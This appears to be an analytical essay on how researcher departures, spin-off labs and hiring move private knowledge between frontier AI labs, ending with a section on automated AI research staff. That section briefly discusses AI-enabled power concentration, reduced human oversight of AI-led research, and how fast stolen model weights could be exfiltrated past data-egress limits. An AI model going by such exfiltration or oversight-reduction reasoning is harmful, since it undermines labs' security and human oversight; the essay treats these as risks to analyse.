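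### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab seemed likely to repeat Anthropic's success. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her, according to the business news site Verdict. They included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who became chief scientist. That July the company raised \$2 billion, 16 times as much as Anthropic raised in its first round, at a valuation of \$12 billion. It was then the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history.

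The team began losing members within months. Andrew Tulloch, one of the six co-founders, left for Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had rehired two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and an early employee, Sam Schoenholz. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's \$12 billion startup* that at least two other researchers left the same week, one of them for OpenAI.

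Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* reports that the three had first told Murati they were unhappy with the lab's direction and proposed that Zoph have the final say on technical decisions. Murati replied that she was unhappy with Zoph's recent productivity. All three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving together. The disagreements that produce spin-offs can also break them up, and even sooner, because staff at a year-old lab have had little time to become loyal to it.

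Money also mattered. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people were getting "insane packages" to return, and suggested that OpenAI may have seen a chance to spoil Murati's fundraising. A new lab can offer shares that might one day be worth billions, but it cannot match the cash Meta or Google pays, and shares in a company about to go public are less risky. Some staff had also been frustrated that Thinking Machines had no clear product plan. Its only product at the time was Tinker, a service for adapting other companies' open-weight models.

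In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave. She said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

OpenAI didn't keep everyone it had won back. Within eight months of returning, Zoph and Metz were both working for its competitors. Zoph left again by June, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), and in August he became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). He had spent six years at Google Brain, one of DeepMind's predecessors, before he first joined OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*.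 Metz joined Meta the same week Zoph joined DeepMind, according to a source who spoke to Fried for *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

On the turnover view, spin-offs carry knowledge out of the leading lab. In this case OpenAI, the leading lab, rehired three of its former researchers, who brought back whatever they had learned at Thinking Machines. New labs may leak more than old ones, because each founder knows nearly everything about the lab's work and large labs can outbid new ones for any one person. But OpenAI then lost two of the three to companies that were behind it, which fits the turnover view.

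#### What the lab has built since

Thinking Machines kept going without them. In March 2026 it committed to using at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips from early 2027, a scale that only the largest labs have approached, as Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reported. Nvidia announced at the same time that it had made a "significant investment" in the lab. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said a gigawatt data centre costs \$50 billion or more, so the \$2 billion Thinking Machines raised in 2025 would cover at most 4 percent of one, and it will need partners or lenders to pay for the rest. By September it was in talks to raise another \$5 billion to \$6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise \$6bn, The Information reports*.

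The lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), said plainly that it was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters at a time and learned from 45 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which models divide text and other data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the main training run needed roughly

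$$6 \times (41\times10^{9}) \times (45\times10^{12}) \approx 1.1\times10^{25}$$

operations. That is about half of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, a model that OpenAI had finished training four years earlier, and about a forty-fifth of its figure for Grok 4. Better methods let Inkling do far more with this compute than GPT-4 could. On Design Arena, where people compare web apps without knowing which model built them, Inkling scored 1,257, just below GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,260. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,329, and would win about 60 percent of comparisons with Inkling if the site's ratings work like those in chess. But building web apps is only one skill.

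Inkling 2 Small followed in November. It scored 31 points on Artificial Analysis's index, up from 13 for the earlier Inkling-Small, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). That score would make it the best open-weight model from outside China once Thinking Machines published the weights, which it planned to do the following week. Amazon's Ergo probably took that position on 1 December. Thinking Machines has lost four of its six founders, but it can evidently still improve quickly, at least from a low base.

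It is also too early to call Thinking Machines a failure. It released its first model 17 months after its founding. At that age, Anthropic was still finishing the first version of Claude and had released nothing. If Thinking Machines took as long as Anthropic did to reach parity, it would get there in about March 2028. Unlike Thinking Machines, however, Anthropic kept all its founders for at least four years, and it was chasing a frontier that moved much more slowly.

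### Labs that are trying something else

Several of the newer labs are not competing to build the best language model. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes the largest bet on a single method, David Silver's lab Ineffable Intelligence, which hopes to reach superintelligence with reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Four of the six people who joined as "cofounders" in September had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, the program that beat leading players at the video game StarCraft II. Unlike xAI, Ineffable therefore starts with a team that has already done difficult work together.

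Yann LeCun left Meta after 12 years to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), which works on world models that learn to simulate how the physical world behaves. Verdict reported that he could not pursue this research properly at Meta, which was concentrating on language models. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, has said almost nothing publicly about what his company, Safe Superintelligence, is building. He has said that it might release no product until it finds a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe. Co-founder Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, after Meta had tried to buy the company.

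These labs are poor tests of whether departures shorten leads, because Silver and LeCun think their old employers' methods are the wrong ones. What they remember of those employers' language models mostly goes unused, at least until they change course or join a competitor. Neither man's lab will threaten anyone's lead unless he is right, and in that case knowing the old methods would be of little help.

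Spin-off labs also have practical reasons to avoid competing directly with the leading labs. A lab with \$1 billion cannot buy as much compute as OpenAI, but it can be the best-funded lab in a field that OpenAI neglects. Such a lab doesn't need to serve customers, so it can spend nearly all its compute on research.

### When the old employer pays

On 5 August 2026, four of Google's most senior researchers announced that they were leaving to found Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean had been at Google for 27 years. He and Oriol Vinyals had led the development of Gemini together (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). The other two were Quoc Le, a founding member of Google Brain, and Sanjay Ghemawat, who with Dean designed much of the software that runs Google's data centres.

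Discovery Loop aims to automate whole cycles of research with AI systems that propose, run and learn from thousands of experiments at a time. It intends to use them on science and engineering, but *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* (Kumar, 2026) reports that it is also interested in using AI to create more powerful AI. Dean's announcement, quoted in Jacobs's *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, put machine learning first among the fields to automate. If that part of the plan works, the company will compete with every frontier lab, including Google's.

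Alphabet, Google's parent company, nevertheless owns a stake in Discovery Loop and is supplying its compute for at least the first year, State of AI's *The Great Unbundling of the AI Lab* (2026) reported, citing GeekWire. Google has also set up an incubator for start-ups by former staff, which The Next Web's *Google taps its alumni network for a new AI startup incubator* described as a way to turn a loss into an early stake. OpenAI, by contrast, asked its investors not to back five competitors, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, the Financial Times reported in October 2024.

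Funding a spin-off gives the parent a share of the profits and may keep the founders from joining a rival. Noam Shazeer, who had led Gemini with Dean and Vinyals, had gone to OpenAI in June. Google presumably prefers having four people at a friendly start-up that runs on its chips to losing four more to OpenAI. The arrangement might also let Google see what they are doing, although the terms are not public.

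However, owning a stake in a competitor does little to protect a lead. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents obtained by The New York Times, but had no voting rights. It has supplied Anthropic with chips for years, and Anthropic has passed it anyway. Google profits from this as a shareholder, but it has still fallen behind a competitor. It would be in the same position if Discovery Loop built a better model than Gemini.

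Google's results are an early test of how much these people mattered. State of AI estimated that Alphabet's market value fell by some \$180 billion to \$250 billion on the day of the announcement, though investors were also reacting to the news that Demis Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of DeepMind. State of AI also argued that a strong Gemini 4 would seriously weaken the idea that a few researchers decide a lab's fate. Gemini 4 was strong, and its Neon version was among the top three models on Artificial Analysis's index in November. But Dean and Vinyals had left only a few months earlier and had probably done much of the work on it, so the model after Gemini 4 will be a better test.

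### What it takes to catch up

Anthropic had experienced founders who stayed together, backers who could supply compute on the leader's scale, and about three years to catch up. Each of the other labs has lacked at least one of these. xAI had the compute, but half its founders left within three years. Mistral's founders stayed, but it could not keep up once the frontier began to move faster. Thinking Machines had experienced founders, but most of them left before it had compute on that scale.

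The success of some young Chinese labs supports the idea that keeping a team together matters. Kahn and Goldman pointed out that DeepSeek and Moonshot had built competitive models while American start-ups struggled, and that the Chinese labs do not recruit from the same pool. An American start-up has to keep people whom OpenAI, Google and Meta all want. DeepSeek and Moonshot also face competition for staff at home, but their staff probably get fewer offers worth tens of millions of dollars.

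The table also makes spin-offs look more successful than they were, because it leaves out most of those that gave up. Inflection AI, which a co-founder of DeepMind helped to start in 2022, raised about \$1.5 billion and said in March 2024 that its latest model nearly matched GPT-4. Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff that same month. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June. Google paid more than \$2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team from Character.ai, and Nvidia has since hired the team behind Essential AI, which included another of the transformer's inventors, Axios reported. These acqui-hires, deals in which a company pays mainly for another's staff, brought the researchers' knowledge back to large companies.

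A rough list of labs founded by veterans of the large labs between 2019 and 2023 would include those four plus Cohere, H Company, Mistral, xAI and Anthropic. One of the nine has taken first place. Treating them as a random sample of such labs gives a 90 percent interval for the chance of success that runs from under 1 percent to 43 percent. The true uncertainty is even wider, because the sample is not random and several of the labs never tried to build the best general model. We can still say that spin-offs usually fail to reach the front, and that one success was enough to change who leads.

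Anthropic may not be the first spin-off to reach the frontier. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI in 2015, and OpenAI later built GPT-3 and GPT-4 with the transformer, which Google had invented. OpenAI's other founders came from many places, so it was only partly a spin-off. Still, Google lost its lead to a lab that one of its researchers had helped start, and OpenAI later lost its lead to Anthropic.

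When a spin-off overtakes its parent, its own lead may last just as long or longer. Anthropic might hold first place for longer than OpenAI did if its staff are more loyal, as their resistance to Meta's offers in 2025 suggested. But it now has more secrets worth taking and many more people who know them, and some of its former researchers have already founded their own lab, Mirendil.

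## What passes to a rival when it hires researchers

Researchers who leave Google DeepMind are more likely to join a rival than to found one. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Their new employers already had the chips, so these recruits, unlike the founders of a spin-off lab, could use what they knew straight away.

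Nolan published these figures, which come from the data firm Zeki and are the best public data on moves between labs. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies, including research scientists, research engineers and machine-learning engineers. It left out managers and executives, so it missed some of the people who know most about a lab's plans.

### Who is gaining researchers

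Zeki also compared how many people joined each lab with how many left. The last column of the table shows how many of each company's hires from the previous two years were still there. Those figures come from the investment firm SignalFire, as reported by Fortune (2025).

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Period | Yearly growth in technical staff since 2022 | Two-year retention, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
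| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not reported | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% | 78% |

DeepMind's ratio has clearly fallen from about 12 in 2023, but comparing its ratio of 2 with Anthropic's 22 is misleading. DeepMind's ratio is for a quarter that had not ended when Zeki compiled the data, while the others are for 2025. DeepMind's ratio for 2025 was probably higher than 2.

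A high ratio can also mean that a lab is growing fast, and not that its staff are loyal. If a lab's staff grows by $G$ people in a year, and $R$ people join for each one who leaves, then

$$\text{departures} = \frac{G}{R-1}$$

At Anthropic's growth rate, a lab with 100 people would have 252 a year later. If 22 people joined for each one who left, about 7 would have left during that year, or 4 percent of the average headcount. The same calculation for OpenAI gives 14 percent. SignalFire (2026) put the figure for engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9 percent. My estimates for the two labs are rough because they combine growth averaged over several years with ratios of arrivals to departures from 2025, but they are still a better guide to leaks than the ratios alone. If thirty people know a secret, the chance that at least one of them leaves within seven weeks is about 15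 percent at Anthropic's departure rate and 45 percent at OpenAI's.

If Anthropic stopped growing, its ratio would fall to 1 even if its staff were no more likely to leave. Slower growth may explain some of DeepMind's decline in the same way.

Zeki sells its data, and outsiders cannot check it. Zeki Data (2025) called it the most accurate of its kind ever created, but public profiles have obvious gaps. For example, a researcher on garden leave in Britain may still appear to work at DeepMind. SignalFire's retention rate for Meta covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI group separately. The two firms also disagree about Meta's ratio of hires to departures. SignalFire counted two engineers joining for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), while Zeki counted three.

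DeepMind gained more language-model and multimodal specialists than it lost over the past year, although Nolan's article describes Zeki's finding as a net loss. These specialists made up 19.2 percent of the people who left and only 15.6 percent of those who joined, but about twice as many people joined as left. For every 100 people who left, DeepMind lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31.

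### Moves that widen a lead

Departures shorten a lead when people leave the leading lab, as they were doing in mid-2025. OpenAI ranked first on the capabilities index at the time, and SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic took first place about a year later. This fits the turnover view, though people may have joined Anthropic because they could see it was doing well.

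Anthropic is now ahead, and the many researchers it hires from DeepMind should help it stay ahead, so frequent moves alone don't necessarily make leads short.

There is some evidence that hiring AI workers helps a firm hire more of them. Li and colleagues estimated that an American firm's rate of new AI hires from 2010 to 2022 rose with its past hires to the power of 1.046, so a firm with ten times as many past hires would attract about 11 times as many new ones. For other jobs the exponent was 0.965, which gives about 9 times as many. The difference is small, but a famous recruit can have a larger effect. Two of John Jumper's colleagues on the protein-folding program AlphaFold, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him from DeepMind to Anthropic.

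A lead should shrink even if researchers move equally in both directions. When a researcher changes labs, the old lab loses their work but keeps most of what they knew, because colleagues and documents remain. Suppose the leading lab and its closest rival exchange ten equally good researchers. Neither gains any labour, but the rival learns more than the leader does because its new hires know how the better models work.

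The leading lab's advantage grows only if the extra people help it more than its own departures help its rivals. We can't tell from Zeki's ratios whether this is happening, because they measure the balance of arrivals and departures. How much rivals gain depends on how many people leave the leading lab to join them, and Nolan's article gives destinations for the people who left DeepMind but not for those who left Anthropic.

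### What Shazeer and Jumper could take with them

*Pathways to AGI*, a paper from May 2026, argues that key people have carried knowledge between labs when they changed jobs. It traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every important frontier model through OpenAI to Google Brain. This shows who worked where, but not what they passed on. Google Brain also published a great deal, so other labs could have learned from its papers, and the field is so small that we could find a similar link between almost any two labs.

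According to Axios, the most sought-after researchers have judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit others. Trade-secret law does little to stop them from using any of this in a new job.

Noam Shazeer has left Google twice. He first left to co-found Character.ai because Google was slow to release LaMDA, an early chatbot he had helped build. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal that was formally a licence for the start-up's technology, at a reported \$2.7 billion, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026). He left again in June 2026 to join OpenAI.

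None of Shazeer's moves clearly affected which lab led. His knowledge of LaMDA did not take Character.ai to the frontier, and OpenAI, which he had not yet joined, beat Google to a popular chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the capabilities index the year after he returned to Google, but a very large team built it. Kahn noted that when Shazeer left for OpenAI, Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards. OpenAI therefore probably had less to learn from him than Google would have had from someone moving the other way.

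Jumper's departure is an even weaker example of a leak that could end a lead in language models. He is an expert on predicting protein structures, and Anthropic wants to do more in biology. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind. Google could lose its lead in AI for biology through those departures while rivals learn little about how to train Gemini.

Neither man has said publicly why he left. Kahn doubts that it was mainly for money, since both were already very well paid. He thinks both had probably received the fast-vesting stock options that Google introduced to keep its top researchers. Such options make a rival's offer less tempting at first, but people who receive their pay sooner give up less by leaving later.

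### Meta's recruiting in 2025

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. That summer, the company tried to return to the frontier of AI by recruiting from its rivals. It also bought 49 percent of the data company Scale AI for about \$14 billion and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work.

Nobody has published a full list of the people Meta hired. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market*, an automated compilation of press reports, counts 29 researchers and technical leaders who joined Meta from other frontier labs between January 2025 and August 2026, including 13 from OpenAI and 13 from DeepMind. Keenable's separate compilation, *frontier lab talent flows*, counts 14 from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group. Both counts omit anyone the press did not write about.

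Meta reportedly offered leading researchers between \$200 million and \$500 million (Wang, Feng and Sun, *AI Spillover is Different*, 2025). In October 2025 it cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division, so it was replacing staff as well as adding them.

The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Some of that jump had little to do with the recruits, because Llama 4 Maverick was not a reasoning model, and by 2026 every leading lab knew how to build one.

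Artificial Analysis has changed its index several times, so we should compare Meta with the top model at each date. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

| Date of comparison | Meta's model | Score | Top model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Muse Spark, from April | 43 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 17 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
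| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2, from August | 57 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 9 |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |

In September, the preview of Muse Spark 1.3 matched the score of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 12 weeks earlier. Meta had therefore come within about three months of the frontier, about 14 months after its main wave of hiring. It has not taken first place, and the top three models in November came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on a revised index that month, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

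Fortune (2026) reported that Meta said it had rebuilt its training methods over nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If better algorithms normally make training half an order of magnitude more efficient each year, as Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed, a tenfold gain takes two years. Meta released Muse Spark one year after Llama 4, so by that measure it gained roughly one year of algorithmic progress beyond the normal rate.

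I think that year is a generous estimate of what the recruits were worth. Llama 4 was a poor starting point, and some of the improvement could have come from reading papers by DeepSeek and others. Meta was also buying a great deal of compute. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) put Meta's planned American spending on AI at more than \$600 billion over three years. At \$200 million each, all 29 recruits would have cost less than 1 percent of that.

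The Chinese lab Z.ai also did about as well as Meta without a comparable hiring spree. Its GLM-5.2 tied with Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and its GLM-5.3 was one point behind the version of Muse Spark 1.3 that Meta released publicly in September. Distillation may have helped Z.ai, and Chinese models tend to do well on this index, but the comparison suggests a company with Meta's money could have got close to the frontier without recruiting so many people from OpenAI and DeepMind.

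Meta has had trouble keeping its recruits. Wired reported in August 2025 that two of them went back to OpenAI within weeks. Andrew Tulloch, a Thinking Machines co-founder and one of the highest-paid people in the industry, left after less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant and a new family of models. Keenable counted 18 people who left Meta for other frontier labs, including five for OpenAI and four for xAI. Some of them may have brought along what they had learned from former OpenAI colleagues at Meta, so xAI could have picked up an OpenAI method without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

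The recruits' most specific knowledge was probably out of date before it could help Meta's models. Someone who left OpenAI in June 2025 knew about the models it was preparing that summer. By the time Muse Spark came out, first place on the capabilities index had changed hands twice and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. A lab that did not have to rebuild its training methods could use a recruit's knowledge sooner. But for Meta, hiring was a way to rejoin the leading group over about a year, which was much too slow to end a seven-week lead.

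### What economists have measured

The older studies of learning by hiring used patents to track knowledge. Three recent papers instead combine employment records with company accounts to estimate what firms gain from hiring people who work on AI.

Wang and colleagues used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to study 3,502 listed American firms. For each firm, they calculated how much AI work went on at the companies it hired from:

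$$\text{AI pool} = \sum_i p_i \times \frac{\text{AI workers at company } i}{\text{all workers at company } i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the firm's AI recruits who came from company $i$. A bank that took half its recruits from a company where 10 percent of staff worked on AI, and half from one where 2 percent did, would have an AI pool of 6 percent.

After adjusting for materials, capital and labour, they estimated the pool's contribution to sales at about 0.5 percent. The equation uses logarithms, so doubling the pool goes with about 0.35 percent more sales. That is small, but AI workers were only about 0.2 percent of all staff.

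The effect may not be causal, because well-run firms may both sell more and hire from better places. Wang and colleagues tried to address this by using differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes. Enforcement affects who can move but should not directly affect the hiring firm's sales. The effect remained positive. But non-competes are unenforceable in California, which also has many of the best technology companies, so the method may partly capture the benefits of hiring from those companies. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without firms based in California, but the other firms could still have hired from Californian companies.

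They also concluded that firms gain most by hiring from companies with flat hierarchies, where staff do more varied work. If so, siloing might reduce what a departing researcher can pass on. I am sceptical, because they may have found only that firms gain more by hiring from big companies. They measured flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, with a maximum of 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and 6 levels scores 10.

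Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, found a larger effect. They identified about 2,000 leading AI scientists by how often others cited them, then traced some 22,000 of their former students and postdocs who took jobs in the United States. They report that doubling the number of these people a listed firm has hired raises its output, for given inputs, by 6 to 13 percent, though their coefficients imply 4 to 9 percent.

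Baviskar and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms. They acknowledge that this does not rule out that firms hire such students when they already expect to grow. Their stronger evidence of causation comes from what happened after firms filed their first AI patent, so it does not directly test hiring. The students also brought knowledge from universities, which mostly publish their work, so the result is little evidence about private knowledge passing between competitors.

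In their talent-network paper, Li and colleagues scored each firm by how many AI workers it hired from firms that were themselves central to the network. A firm whose score rose by one standard deviation had a market value about 2.3 percent higher the next year, after they adjusted for its size and assets. They also found that 136 firms whose position improved sharply became worth about 10 percent more than similar firms whose position had not, though the evidence that their earnings rose was weaker.

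Li and colleagues point out that investors and researchers may both be drawn to a company whose prospects are improving. Firms with more AI employees were also worth slightly less once the equation included the network score and the other controls. It is hard to believe that hiring AI staff makes a firm less valuable, so I would not read either that result or the 2.3 percent as the effect of hiring.

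We can't tell from the three papers how much of its lead a lab loses when a researcher leaves. They cover listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the AI workers they count have never trained a frontier model. They measure sales, output and market value once a year, too seldom to capture leads that last weeks or months. They also measure what the hiring firm gained but not how far ahead the old employer was, so a firm that gained a lot from its recruits may not have got any closer to the leader.

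### How to measure lost months

To find out, a researcher would need to know when each lab first used particular techniques and who knew about them. Let $T$ be the time between the leading lab's first use of a technique and a rival's. The time lost through hiring is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[T \mid \text{rival hired nobody who knew it}] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid \text{rival hired someone who did}]$$

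The labs probably have most of this information. Their experiment logs would show when they first tried a technique, and a lab that restricts access to its best ideas must keep some record of who has it. But no lab has published such records, and anyone studying this would need them from at least two competitors.

Even then, the simple comparison could mislead, because a rival may hire an expert in a technique it is already about to adopt. DeepMind's garden leave offers a way around this problem. It delays some departing British staff from joining a competitor, while Californian colleagues who know the same things can join one at once. If rivals adopted DeepMind's techniques sooner when they hired the Californians than when they hired the delayed British staff, that would be good evidence that the recruits had brought the techniques with them.

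The effect might be hard to detect. Suppose $T$ typically varies by six months either way from one technique to another, and hiring shortens it by one month. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require more than 500 techniques in each group. If hiring shortened $T$ by three months, about 63 in each group would be enough.

Meta could answer part of the question on its own by publishing how much compute it needed to reach a fixed level of performance in each month after the summer of 2025, and which improvements its recruits had proposed. This would help separate the value of the recruits from that of the chips, though it would not prove that the recruits' ideas came from their old labs.

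## Whether automated research staff would end the leak

A lab mostly loses private knowledge to rivals through people who change jobs or talk to friends. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading labs' research, and they can't take jobs at rival labs. If labs came to rely on automated research staff, meaning AI systems that do the work of researchers and engineers with little human direction, the leading lab might keep its discoveries to itself for much longer, though it might also start to lose them in other ways.

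### How far automation has gone

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. That figure is a poor guide to how much of the research AI does, because someone still has to decide which code is worth writing.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers more of the job. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic based the estimate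 on ratings by its own models, so the figure is too high if those models give AI too much credit.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

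METR's investigation at Anthropic is the best outside evidence. Globaia reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. But the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

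*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes research engineers, who write and run experiments, from research scientists, who choose them. The report covers a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, when AI was mostly helping with the engineering. One participant from a frontier lab had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

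AI has since improved at the scientists' part of the job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. Knowing which experiment to run next is a large part of what makes a departing researcher valuable, so a model with this skill contains some of the knowledge that labs used to lose only when people left.

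Nobody knows how soon the rest will follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic's figures cover only February to August, so the extrapolation extends a short trend a long way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs its own successor without human help, and adds that such a system is not inevitable.

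So far, automation has not reduced the number of people who could leak. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding human researchers as well as AI workers, so more people than ever know something a rival would want.

### Why the leak might end

A lab can run thousands of copies of a model, and none of them will leave to join or found a competitor. When a copy finishes its task, what it learned stays in the lab's files. If the lab needs more workers, it can start more copies without recruiting people whose loyalty is uncertain.

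If AI did most of the research, fewer people would need to understand each discovery. Toner and colleagues expect that such research would produce less human-readable work and leave people less time to review it. This would make human oversight harder, as they warn, but it would also protect secrets, because employees can't tell a rival about a method they never understood.

Siloing would also slow research less in an automated lab. At Los Alamos, Groves wanted to compartmentalize the work, but Oppenheimer wanted open discussion. An automated lab could have both, because copies of a model could read each other's results in full while each employee saw only a small part.

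Faster research makes departures matter less, because the rate at which people resign doesn't depend on how fast the research is going. Suppose five people know a secret and each has a 5 percent chance of leaving each year. The chance that at least one leaves within a year is 23 percent. If AI made research ten times as fast, the lab would make a year's progress in about five weeks, and the chance of a departure in that time would be under 3 percent.

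*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, similarly argues that people who try to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could replace those others. A lab's leaders likewise need their researchers' cooperation, and a researcher who objects to what the lab is doing can leave with its knowledge.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western governments merged their countries' leading AI efforts into one. The research group thought there would be "fewer actors with the technical expertise and incentives to expose malpractice", and that a single project could more easily keep its best systems to itself because no competitor would force it to sell them. Forethought called the paper a rough research note and was writing about mergers, but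 a lab that replaced its researchers with AI would also leave fewer experts who could see what it was doing. If its lead grew long enough, it would also have less need to sell its best model.

### Where the knowledge could go instead

The leak might continue even if AI did most of a lab's work. A handful of directors would still know which lines of research had worked and what the lab planned next, and each of them would be more valuable to a rival than any one researcher is today.

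In the earlier example, catching up was worth \$5 billion to a rival, and each of fifty researchers held 2 percent of what it needed. Suppose instead that ten directors each know half of what the rival needs. The rival could offer any of them up to \$2.5 billion, and matching that offer for all ten would cost the leader \$25 billion. The leader is worse off than before because directors who meet every week know many of the same things.

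However, a lab can give ten people much larger stakes than it can give a thousand. If ten directors each owned 2 percent of a lab worth \$500 billion, each would have \$10 billion, more than the rival in the example could gain by catching up. Their combined stake would be a fifth of the company, which is large but possible. Pakes and Nitzan's remedy of giving key people a share of what they could take away therefore works better in an automated lab. But it does little to prevent disagreements, which have caused many of the important departures, and directors would have many reasons to disagree while handing their lab's research over to AI.

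#### Weights and logs

Stolen weights used to be of little help in training a successor, but if the model can do research, the thief can use it as research staff to develop one.

Copying the weights can be quick. Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion parameters, so at one byte each it would fill about a terabyte. A gigabit-per-second connection could send that out in just over two hours. A lab can make this harder by limiting how fast data leaves its systems, which Anthropic said in May 2025 it had begun to do. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take nine days, and someone would have a good chance of noticing.

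The lab's research records would be much easier to take. Human researchers keep much of what they know in their heads, including why they gave up on an idea. AI agents that hand work to one another have to write more of it down. A million experiment summaries of 5 kilobytes each would total 5 gigabytes, which would take little more than an hour to copy even on the slow connection. So a lab that protects its weights by limiting outgoing data could still lose a written account of everything it has tried.

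A stolen model without those records would still be very good at research in general and would retain whatever findings the lab had trained into it, but it might repeat many of the lab's failed experiments. The thief would also need chips. A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, and would have less compute left for their experiments.

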